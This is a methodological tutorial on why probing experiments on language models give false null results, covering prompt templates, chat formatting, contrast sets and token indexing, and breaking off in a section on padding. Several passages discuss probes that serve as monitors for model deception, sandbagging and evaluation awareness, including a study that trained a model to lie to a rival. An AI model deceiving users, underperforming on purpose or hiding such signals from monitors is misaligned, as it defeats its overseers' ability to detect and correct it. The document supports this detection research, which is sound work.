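# False Null Results in Probing Experiments, and the Reproduction Checks That Catch Them

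## What a probing experiment does and how it can miss a signal

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds internally. A researcher runs texts through a language model, records some of the numbers the model computes along the way, and trains a second, much simpler model (the probe) to predict some property of each text from those numbers alone. In the short survey *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 that looked for grammatical properties and word meanings. Researchers now also probe for whether a statement is true, whether a model is deceiving its user, and whether it recognises that it is being tested.

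If the probe predicts the property well on texts outside its training set, the information was in the numbers. A probe that does no better than guessing is harder to interpret, because the same score can have different causes. The model may not encode the property, or it may encode it but the experimenter looked in the wrong place, used the wrong kind of probe, or made a mistake in the code.

A probing experiment can test whether something inside a small open model, such as the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, separates true sentences from false ones. The model might read "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Japan.", along with similar pairs for hundreds of other cities. The sentence pattern comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which uses one true and one false statement per city and draws the false countries in proportion to how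 often each country appears in the true statements. Without that step, a probe could score well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true. Marks and Tegmark found that larger models represented truth more clearly and more generally, and their smallest model had 7 billion parameters. A null result on a 1.5-billion-parameter model would therefore be easy to believe, which is a good reason to check it carefully.

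### From text to activations

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and are often whole short words. A typical tokeniser cuts the Paris sentence into eight tokens: "The", "city", "of", "Paris", "is", "in", "France" and the full stop. Many tokenisers also add a special beginning-of-sequence token at the front.

The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, which in the Qwen model is a list of 1,536 numbers. A stack of blocks, or layers, then updates these vectors. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum at each position is the residual stream. In the notation of Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*,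 $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after block $\ell$, and $h_t^{(0)}$ is the embedding. Leaving out some normalisation steps, a typical block computes

$$u_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)},\dots,h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = u_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(u_t^{(\ell)}\big).$$

An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) counts the embedding as layer 0, so the Qwen model, with 28 blocks, has 29 layers. The eight-token Paris sentence therefore yields 29 × 8 = 232 activations.

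Most of these 232 places are useless for the question. The attention formula runs only from position 1 to position $t$, so information flows only forward. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, probe the end of a statement for this reason, because at the first word of "The earth is round" the model has not yet processed the rest. The Paris sentences are identical through the word "in", so the activations at those six tokens are identical at every layer, and no probe could tell the sentences apart there. That rules out 174 of the 232 places, regardless of how much geography the model has learned.

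### Fitting and scoring a probe

The experimenter now has an activation $x_i$ for each sentence $i$ and a label $y_i$, 1 for true and 0 for false. A linear probe turns each activation into a score by taking a weighted sum of its numbers. The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression, which models the probability that a sentence is true as

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

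and picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum penalises confident wrong answers. The last term, L2 regularisation, keeps the weights small so that the probe fits less of the noise. Papers often report the setting $C$ from the software library scikit-learn, which is the inverse of the regularisation strength, so a small $C$ means strong regularisation.

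A simpler probe needs no training. Average the activations of the true sentences, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \theta^\top x .$$

This is the difference-in-means direction. Marks and Tegmark found that it classified about as well as logistic regression on their larger models but worse on the 7-billion-parameter model, so the choice between the two methods could matter on a small model. When training and test sentences come from the same distribution, they correct for other features that vary within each class by scoring with $\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations around their class means. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the same corrected direction, given enough data.

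The experimenter scores the probe on sentences kept out of the fit. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random true sentence gets a higher score than a random false one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big).$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of sentence $i$, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of true and false sentences. Suppose two true sentences score 2 and 0.5, and two false ones score 1 and −1. The true sentence scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance level is 0.5. Flipping the sign of every score turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$, so a value near 0 means the probe separates true from false sentences almost perfectly, but with the sign reversed.

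### Six choices

Before any score comes out, the experimenter has made six choices, in this order:

1. Prompt: the bare sentence, a question such as "Is this statement true?" around it, or the chat template, the role markers that an instruction-tuned model expects around each turn.
2. Tokens: how the tokeniser cuts up the result, which special tokens it adds, and which index "France" ends up at.
3. Position: the country, the full stop, or an average over several tokens.
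4. Layer: which of the 29 to read, and at exactly which point of the forward pass to copy the vector (the hook point).
5. Centring: whether to subtract the mean activation before fitting, and whether to rescale as well.
6. Labels and fit: which sentences count as true, how many to use, which kind of probe, and how strong a penalty.

A mistake early in the list carries through to the end. No penalty setting will rescue a probe that reads the token "of".

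Some papers state nearly all of this. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a probe of a model's beliefs that reads the last token of each statement, without a chat template, at layers at least 40% of the way through the model. The probe is a logistic regression with $C = 0.01$, fitted to activations rescaled to zero mean and unit variance. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) also gives the hook point (the residual stream entering block 15 of 30), the number of training examples (20,000) and the chance level (5%, for 20 classes).

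Other descriptions omit details that can greatly affect the result. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) rebuilt a published pipeline for detecting whether models recognise an evaluation. It tested 12 variants, all consistent with the published description, which differed in details such as whether to drop the beginning-of-sequence token before averaging. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, roughly ten times as much as the differences between the models.

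### Null results and their five causes

A null result is a score that does not exceed the level the experimenter set in advance as evidence of a signal. That level has to lie above 0.5, because a useless probe will land a little above or below chance by luck. For a fixed probe and unrelated labels, the AUROC has mean 0.5 and, if no scores tie, standard deviation

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}} .$$

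With 20 true and 20 false test sentences, $\sigma_0$ is 0.092, and a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.65 to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 500 of each, 0.53 is enough. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) multiplies $\sigma_0$ by 1.4 before testing, because cross-validation (refitting the probe several times, each time on a different part of the data) widened the spread beyond what the formula gives. The factor comes from running the whole pipeline on pure noise.

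*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that if a probe gives two inputs different outputs, the model must represent them differently, but if the outputs are the same, the model may or may not represent them differently. A linear probe reduces 1,536 numbers to one, so two representations can differ in many ways that don't change the probe's output.

A null result has five possible causes. One is that the model does not encode the property, which is a true null. The other four produce false nulls.

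**The property is not encoded.** The model may never have learned where Paris is. Marks and Tegmark used simple statements that their models very likely understood, partly to avoid this problem. With deception, a model might not need to encode the property at all, even if its behavior looks deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that is only a huge lookup table of stored responses. An observer might class some of those responses as strategic deception, but the model has no obvious need for an internal state that marks them as deceptive.

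**A probe can miss a signal that is encoded at another position or layer.** *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a model will emit a particular marker. Just before the model starts its written reasoning, the best of ten probes reached a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. Later in the reasoning, scores fell near chance on two benchmarks, while on a third some probes still reached about 0.70 at the end. These signals are weak even at the best position, but someone who sampled only the middle of the reasoning could have missed them on some benchmarks.

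The choice of layer raises the same doubt about a well-known negative result. Levinstein and Herrmann tried an unsupervised probe, which learns without truth labels, on three late layers of LLaMA 30B and got accuracies of 50 to 57%, effectively chance. A commenter replied that the best probe on Llama 3.3 70B was at layer 22 of 80. That probe was trained with labels on a different model, so the comment does not overturn the result, but it is a reason to check the middle layers.

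**The signal is encoded in a form the probe cannot read.** Suppose a model marks true sentences by giving two internal features the same sign. True sentences are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the difference-in-means direction is zero. Every linear probe gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5, although a small neural network would separate the classes easily. A linear probe can also miss a linear signal if another direction fits its training examples equally well and the probe learns that one instead.

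A probe can miss a signal because of a bug in the code. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports two faults in its own pipeline. One was a duplicated beginning-of-sequence token. The other was a random split of data that came in near-identical pairs with opposite labels, which put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance, and rose to 0.56 when the pairs were kept together. The corrected figure is still low, so at that layer the fault distorted a weak result rather than hiding a strong one. The Paris sentences also come in such pairs, and code that splits them at random runs without an error message.

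**The sample is too small.** If the probe's true AUROC is 0.62 and the test set has 20 sentences of each kind, the measured score will fall below the 0.65 threshold more often than not. With 40 training sentences and 1,536 numbers per activation, a linear probe can normally separate any labelling of the training set, including a random one, so a perfect fit is little evidence that the probe will work on new sentences. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) adds that larger probes need more data. A pipeline's sensitivity is how often it would detect a signal of a given strength, and *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) says this must be measured separately from the false alarm rate.

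### Why false nulls have had less attention

Most of the methodological debate about probing concerns misleadingly high scores. Belinkov reviews worries that a probe memorises its training data, that even random features score well, and that a model may not use the information a probe finds. The best-known remedy, the control task with shuffled labels, also guards against misleading success. *False Sense of Security* (2025) continues this emphasis, reporting that probes for malicious requests score 99.6% on familiar data but 29.5% on another collection of harmful prompts.

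Researchers have scrutinized low probe scores less than high ones. Belinkov quotes an early paper's claim that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Braun is more cautious and calls a negative result "weak evidence of absence". The imbalance is probably partly practical. Shuffling labels to check a high score takes almost no effort, whereas checking a null requires a signal that the experimenter already knows is there. Papers also tend to focus on what a probe found.

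The harm from a false null is easiest to see with deception. Developers may want to use a truth probe to monitor a model that has learned to lie. If the probe fails, they may conclude that the model has no internal signal of its deception, or has learned to hide it, and abandon a monitor that would have worked if the probe had been fitted better.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a case where that conclusion would be wrong. In his game the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. He trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival on every test trial. A truth probe fitted on ally conversations alone then scored an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival ones, while a probe fitted on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit and the answer the model should give are always the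 same with an ally and opposite with a rival, so ally conversations alone could not teach the first probe which of the two to track. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, and it may only have read a copy of the bit kept from the prompt. Still, the truth could be decoded from the activations, and someone using a one-sided test for scores above chance would have recorded the first probe's result as a null.

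Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found a similar problem in a less artificial setting, the Gemma 3 family from 1 to 27 billion parameters. With standard training data, deception probes seemed to perform worse on larger models. When he added more varied writing styles to the training data, mean AUROC on unseen styles rose to 0.979–0.983 for both the 4 and 27 billion parameter models. He attributed the apparent decline to narrow training data.

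## Writing the prompt: templates, chat formatting and contrast sets

The prompt can hide a signal in two ways. First, a language model computes what helps it predict the next token, and the truth of a bare sentence may not help it predict what follows, so a probe for truth may have nothing to find. Second, most probes are built from a contrast between two sets of prompts, and a probe can pick up any difference between them, including differences the experimenter didn't intend.

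### Does the model need a question?

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, an early test of how prompts affect probing, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on Llama 2 models to predict where a place is, or when an event happened, from the activation at the last token of its name. They expected the prompt to matter little because almost anything could follow a name, so a model that predicts text well should have the main facts ready by then. As expected, asking for the latitude and longitude before naming the place made almost no difference. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by a surprising amount, and using capital letters lowered them somewhat less. For news headlines, the probe did better on a full stop added at the end than on the last word.

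Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, compared Marks and Tegmark's bare city sentences with a template that puts "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and "Answer:" after it. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the bare sentences separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. However, the direction it used was almost orthogonal to the one that worked with the question template, and when they applied the bare-sentence probe to activations from that template, its score dropped sharply at some layers. An experimenter who uses a published truth direction with a different template could therefore easily get a false null.

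Their controls narrow down which part of the template changed the direction. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Keeping the question but leaving out "Answer" gave directions close to those for the bare sentence, so the question alone did not account for the change. Replacing the question with nonsense of the same length and keeping "Answer:" also moved the direction, but less than the full template did.

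Including the question in the prompt had mixed effects on harder tasks. A probe fitted on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to statements about cities without the question, but reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 with it. On some tasks, though, the question lowered the best score or made truth readable only at a later layer.

The wording of a question may matter less than whether the prompt includes one. Poulis and colleagues found that differently worded questions gave similar directions. *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between activations of Qwen3 8B under three wordings of a request for its current answer. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because activations in one model often share a large component that raises the cosine similarity between all of them.

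A missing cue probably does more harm when the property is a label that the text itself does not suggest. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), the base Llama 3.1 model gave the sentiment labels "negative" and "positive" output scores of 0.006 and 0.019 with a minimal prompt, and 0.228 and 0.298 with an instruction. These are outputs, not activations, but a model that is unlikely to name a sentiment next may have no summary of it at the last token. One remedy is prompted probing, which *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes. The experimenter adds a yes-or-no question about the concept (violence, for example) after the passage, then reads the activations.

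### Chat formatting

The chat template, which puts the role markers around each turn, can go wrong in several ways, usually without an error message.

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, built probes to detect made-up answers in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In his pilot runs, he made the prompts by joining strings without the chat template, and all three models continued the text as if it were a document. Using the chat template fixed this. If he had not noticed the problem, he would have labelled these outputs as hallucinations and trained his probes on the wrong labels.

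The chat template is not always the better choice, though. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested the same 200 maths questions with and without it, and the template lowered accuracy on all six models, usually by a lot. So the experimenter has to test both formats. *As a Language Model* (2026) also switches the template on and off, to help separate the effects of the model's weights from those of the format.

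Some chat templates insert a default system message, an opening instruction that applies to the whole conversation, so the same line of code can send different prompts to two models. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints prompts for two model families. LLaDA's template wraps only the user's message, while Dream's also adds the system message "You are a helpful assistant."

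Gemma 2 has no system role, so Noël had to put his instructions in the user turn for that model. A difference between Gemma and the other models could therefore come from the placement. He also found that one published notebook contained both a system-turn and a user-turn version of its prompt, with no record of which had produced the results. The published score for Qwen2.5 0.5B was 0.211. With shuffled labels, the score averaged 0.148 with one version of the prompt and 0.206 with the other, so the published score was either 2.07 or 0.18 standard deviations above the level expected without a signal.

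Some experiments supply text as the model's reply. For example, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, insert a factual statement such as "The blue whale is the..." as the reply and read activations partway through it. If code passes an unfinished reply to the chat template as an ordinary message, the template adds an end-of-turn marker and may then open a second, empty reply. The last token is then a marker instead of the statement's last word. In Hugging Face's transformers library, `continue_final_message=True` leaves the reply open, while `add_generation_prompt=True` starts a new one.

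### Contrast sets

A contrast set is two groups of prompts that differ in the property. The trouble is that they usually differ in other ways as well. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part for the property and a part for the format:

$$x = p\,a + f\,b, \qquad p, f \in \{-1, +1\}, \quad a \perp b .$$

If every evaluation prompt in the contrast set is a multiple-choice question and every ordinary prompt is a casual message, then $p = f$ for every prompt, and the difference-in-means direction is proportional to $a + b$. A casual evaluation prompt ($p = 1$, $f = -1$) gets a score proportional to $\lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2$. If format has the stronger effect ($\lVert b \rVert > \lVert a \rVert$), that score is negative, and the probe classifies the prompt as ordinary use.

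In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested for this on Llama 3.1 8B. She crossed context with format to get four groups of prompts: benchmark questions, conversational tests, ordinary chats, and ordinary chats that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. She fitted one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and chats, and another on all four groups. The table gives the share of each group classed as evaluation at layer 24.

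| Probe fitted on | Benchmark questions | Conversational tests | Ordinary chats | Rewritten chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The 0.0% for conversational tests is a false null if the second probe is right. Someone with only the first probe would have concluded that the model does not recognise a test that looks like a conversation.

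The second probe's results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. Devbunova tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same sources as its training data, and all the ordinary prompts came from ShareGPT, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT. The percentages also depend on a fixed cut-off. In the toy model above, two casual prompts still rank correctly against each other even when both fall on the "ordinary" side, so an AUROC within the casual prompts might have shown the signal that the percentages did not.

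Rewriting prompts to match each other introduces new differences. In Devbunova's first version, the rewriting model sometimes left filled-in answers in the questions, and the first probe classed only 55 to 70% of the questions as evaluation. After she removed the answers, the figure was 94 to 95%. It is safer to start from the same task and vary the framing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this with 16 pairs, each matched in style, length and topic. Even perfect matching would not have helped in Jayabahu's ally conversations, because the true bit and the correct answer were always the same.

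### How much of a score belongs to the template

In an August 2026 preprint, Noël measures how much the score of an evaluation-awareness probe depends on wording alone. He wrote six templates that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, then crossed them to get 36 pairs. All the pairs use byte-identical task texts, so any difference between their probe directions must come from the templates.

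For each pair he computed the difference-in-means direction at every layer and used it to score 400 separate prompts, some from tests and some from real use. The reported number is

$$\max_{\ell}\, \lvert \mathrm{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5 \rvert ,$$

which is 0 at chance and 0.5 for perfect separation in either direction.

On four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, a range that contains the results of two published studies that disagree about the sign. Three of the pairs share one evaluation template, about a trial under human supervision, and differ only in the template for ordinary use:

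| Template for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

For the 7B model, switching from the first template to the second lowers the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.630. With a threshold of 0.65, the first template would have produced a finding and the second a null result.

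A correlation over four models can easily arise by chance. To check this, Noël repeatedly split the 400 prompts in half and computed every pair's trend on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after correcting for the smaller samples, so a pair's trend is mostly a stable feature of that pair.

The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the task texts, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Adding more task texts would not make them more similar, because a single text already gives almost the same direction as the full set (cosine 0.9925). On another researcher's contrast set, where the items vary more in form, one item gave a cosine of 0.138, so the number of items matters there.

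Noël then divides up the variance of the scores. Differences between the models account for 0.8% of it. To see what this means for comparing models, he uses the generalizability coefficient, which comes from the theory of behavioural measurement. It estimates what share of the differences between models' average scores would hold up with other templates and other items. For $k$ template pairs and $n$ blocks of items it is

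$$E\rho^2(k,n) = \frac{M}{M + \dfrac{T}{k} + \dfrac{I}{n} + \dfrac{R}{kn}} .$$

Here $M$ is the variance between models, $T$ is how much the differences between models' scores vary across templates, $I$ is how much they vary across items, and $R$ is the remaining variance. If a template raises every model's score equally, that increase does not enter the formula, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

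Noël reports a coefficient of 0.018 for one template pair and a limit of 0.541 for an endless supply of them. Assume that both figures use the same number of items, and set $M = 1$. The terms that more templates cannot reduce then add up to 1/0.541 − 1, about 0.85, and the terms that shrink with $k$ add up to about 53.7. This gives

$$E\rho^2(1) \approx \frac{1}{1 + 0.85 + 53.7} \approx 0.018, \qquad E\rho^2(9) \approx \frac{1}{1 + 0.85 + 53.7/9} \approx 0.13 .$$

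Nine template pairs are about seven times better than one, but the ranking they produce is still mostly noise. Noël does say that nine pairs reach a coefficient of 0.80, the conventional standard, but only if the models differ as much as their published scores suggest. Those scores span 0.102 in AUROC, while the averages over his templates span 0.023. With a single template pair, even unlimited items would bring the coefficient only to 0.021.

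These exact values come from four models in one family, so they can't be assumed to hold for other models. When Noël repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, some correlations were again positive and others negative, but the model's share of the variance rose to 3.2% and 13.1%, and the coefficient for one pair rose to 0.067 and 0.263. He also designed the templates himself to cover a range, and a more uniform set would have produced less disagreement. The 400 scoring prompts have the same format problem that Devbunova found, since a classifier trained only on word counts separates the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. The experiment therefore shows that the scores are unstable, but not whether the models represent evaluation at all.

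### When one template fails

Natarajan and colleagues found cases where the choice of prompt nearly determined whether the result was a null or a finding. They train each probe on a pair of instructions, by default "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the score, and no other factor explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The layer may have explained little on Gemma partly because they tried only three layers.

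On sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), the probe scored 0.518 with the default pair, which is practically chance, and 0.657 with a pair about concealment. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they know, a pair about lying under pressure raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697.

Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 pairs for each dataset after seeing the scores, which inflates these gains. The choice was stable for the MASK data, though, where the same pair scored best in nine of ten random halves. A single pair chosen on separate validation data raised the average over ten datasets only from 0.689 to 0.721. There may be no prompt that is better in general, so an experimenter with a null result has to try several that suit the property being probed.

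The number of templates to try depends on how often a reasonable template would reveal the signal. If 30% of them would, one template misses it 70% of the time, while nine independent ones all miss it with probability $0.7^9$, about 4%. Nine rewordings of the same question are not independent, so the templates have to differ in more than wording. Trying nine templates also gives nine chances of a false positive, so the threshold for counting a result as positive has to be higher.

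Results can also depend on whether the experimenter refits the probe for each template. In the experiment by Poulis and colleagues, a fixed probe failed on a new template where a refitted one could have worked. Jayabahu found the opposite in his ally-and-rival game. He tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 variants of the system prompt and refitted a truth probe on the ally conversations for each. On the rival conversations, the refitted probes scored anywhere from 0.080 to 1.000, while a fixed probe trained on a reference prompt scored at least 0.875 on every variant. For one variant, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally conversations.

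### A procedure for the prompt

1. **Ask the model first.** Take about 50 items and ask for the property directly, with and without the chat template. Read the full outputs. Text that runs on like a document points to a formatting fault. Start from the format in which the model answers more accurately.

2. **Use at least nine templates that differ in kind.** For the city sentences, cross three instructions (read this sentence, is this correct, is this true or false) with three placements (no chat template, everything in the user's turn, the instruction in the system turn), and add the bare sentence as a tenth. For a contrast between two framings, write three versions of each side and cross them. In Noël's data a change to either side could reverse the trend. Nine is a minimum for a null and far too few for ranking models: when he analysed the two sides separately, he needed 56 evaluation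 templates. The computing cost is small, since his main runs on ten models took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

3. **Print what the model receives.** In the transformers library, `apply_chat_template(messages, tokenize=False)` returns the finished text, and Python's `repr` makes its line breaks and spaces visible. Look at one prompt from each class. Check for a system message that nobody wrote, for an instruction in the wrong turn, and for an end-of-turn marker after a reply that should still be open. Rendering the template around a placeholder, as *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does, shows which tokens it adds after the user's text.

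4. **Compare the two sides by program.** Strip off the templates and have the code stop if the remaining bytes differ. Noël added such a check after saving his prompts to a CSV file had changed the line endings, which reversed the sign of one of his main results.

5. **Look for shortcuts in the contrast set.** Fit a classifier on word counts alone. If it separates the classes, add groups that break the link between property and format, as Devbunova did.

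6. **Keep every score.** For each template, record the result of a fixed probe and of a refitted one, and publish all of them with the exact text of the templates.

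## Turning text into tokens and finding the right one

Once the prompt is chosen, the experimenter has to specify which token to read, usually by index. The country in "The city of Paris is in France." is token 6 for one model and token 7 for another. An index that is off by one rarely causes an error message, because every position has an activation.

Reading the wrong token can easily cause a null result. If the code reads the word "in", where the true and false sentences about a city are still identical, each true sentence gets the same score as its false partner, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. If a test set of complete pairs gives 0.500, the token index is the first thing to check.

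### Counting words

The simplest way to find the country is to count words. The country is the seventh word, so its index is 6 when counting from zero. The table shows the token each of three tokenisers produces at each index, with ␣ marking a leading space.

| Index | Qwen2.5, Paris | Llama 3, Paris | Llama 2, Calgary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The | (start of sequence) | (start of sequence) |
| 1 | ␣city | The | ␣The |
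| 2 | ␣of | ␣city | ␣city |
| 3 | ␣Paris | ␣of | ␣of |
| 4 | ␣is | ␣Paris | ␣Cal |
| 5 | ␣in | ␣is | g |
| **6** | **␣France** | **␣in** | **ary** |
| 7 | . | ␣France | ␣is |
| 8 | | . | ␣in |
| 9 | | | ␣Canada |
| 10 | | | . |

Index 6 is right only for Qwen2.5. Llama 3 adds a beginning-of-sequence token, which raises the index of every other token by one. Llama 2 does the same and also splits "Calgary" into three tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives this split as an example. The splits can be arbitrary. In another of the paper's examples, Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens with a capital letter and four without.

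Tokenisers split names especially often. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) reports that the Pythia tokeniser cut 87% of the names in a standard news dataset into two or more tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 split about 36% of ordinary English nouns, verbs and adjectives, Gemma 2 about 17% and BERT 7%. A pipeline tested only on Paris can therefore read the country for some cities and an earlier word for others. The resulting weak score looks more like a real result than a score of exactly 0.5 would.

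### Character offsets and leading spaces

A better method is to look the word up by its characters. On request, most tokenisers return an offset for each token, which is the pair of character positions where it starts and ends. "France" starts at character 24 and ends just before character 30. But the Qwen tokeniser counts the leading space as part of the token, as a user found for a Qwen3 model in *Qwen tokenizer, omit Ġ from offset_mapping*, so the offset is (23, 30). Code that looks for a token starting at 24 finds nothing. It should look for overlap instead: for a word from $a$ to $b$ and a token from $s_t$ to $e_t$,

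$$s_t < b \quad\text{and}\quad e_t > a .$$

This gives index 6 for Qwen2.5 and, with correct offsets, 7 for Llama 3.

Llama 3's tokeniser has sometimes returned wrong offsets. In justshao's *Unexpected Results from Tokenizer*, the text "Sample input" gives offsets of (0, 0) for "Sample" and (6, 6) for "␣input", so both tokens seem to have no length. Cerebras, a chip company, calls Hugging Face's offsets for this tokeniser buggy in its documentation and replaces them with its own.

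*BUGs on offset-mapping* gives a longer example, in which a user ran "Suppose A represents a certain relation. Infer the relation based on certain examples." through Llama 3. The output has 17 tokens, and only the two pieces of "Suppose" have offsets with nonzero length. The first "relation" is the sixth word, so counting words gives index 5, which is the token "␣a". The right index is 7. That token's offset should be (30, 39) but comes out as (30, 30), so the overlap rule finds no token. If the code uses NumPy's `argmax` to find the match, it gets 0, the index of the beginning-of-sequence token, whose activation is the same for every prompt. The starting positions are still correct in this output, so taking the last token that starts at or before the word's first character gives the right index.

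"Relation" also appears twice in that sentence, and Python's `find` returns only the first occurrence. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) feeds the model each sentence twice and reads the activation at the name in the second copy, so that it can reflect words that come after the name. A search that stops at the first copy loses that benefit. The same error can occur in text that isn't duplicated. In "The city of Mexico City is in Mexico.", a search for the country "Mexico" returns the first word of "Mexico City".

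Many tokenisers attach a space to the word after it, so a space at the end of a prompt can become a token of its own. If a template ends in "Answer: " with a trailing space, code that reads the last token may get that space instead of the colon.

### Special tokens added twice or not at all

Chat templates usually write the beginning-of-sequence token into the text. If the code renders the template as text and then tokenises it, the tokeniser may add a second copy. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns about this and recommends setting `add_special_tokens=False` when tokenising the rendered text. Yen's pipeline had this fault, and a user reports it for Cohere's Aya model in *Special tokens inconsistency*. The faulty call may be in a library the experimenter didn't write. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, irvingjr notes that a widely used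 training library also adds special tokens by default.

With a doubled token, index 7 in the Llama 3 column is "␣in" instead of "␣France". Counting from the end still finds the right token, but the model has processed an input that was rare in its training. The first token also tends to have a very large norm, so it can dominate any average that includes it.

Setting `add_special_tokens=False` prevents a duplicate beginning-of-sequence token in Llama 3 chat prompts, because the chat template already includes one. Bare sentences have no template, so the same setting leaves them without the token. An experiment that compares bare sentences with chat prompts needs a different setting for each.

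A tokeniser can also split a role marker into ordinary tokens. Willison (2024), in *20th August 2024*, shows that Phi-3's tokeniser can encode the marker for the assistant's turn as one special token or as six ordinary ones. The text is the same either way, but the six-token version moves every later index by five, and the model no longer gets the marker it learned in training.

### Padding and truncation

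To run several prompts at once, the code has to make them equally long by adding padding tokens. With Llama 2, the Paris sentence has nine tokens and the Calgary sentence has eleven, so the Paris sentence needs two padding tokens, on the right or on the left:

```
right:    (start) The city of Paris is in France . (pad) (pad)
left:     (pad) (pad) (start) The city of Paris is in France .
Calgary:  (start) The city of Cal g ary is in Canada .
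```

The table shows which token each indexing rule finds.

| Rule | Paris, padded right | Paris, padded left | Calgary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index −1 | padding | full stop | full stop |
| Number of real tokens minus 1 | full stop | ␣in | full stop |
| Last position where the attention mask is 1 | full stop | full stop | full stop |
| Index 7, correct for Paris without padding | ␣France | ␣is | ␣is |

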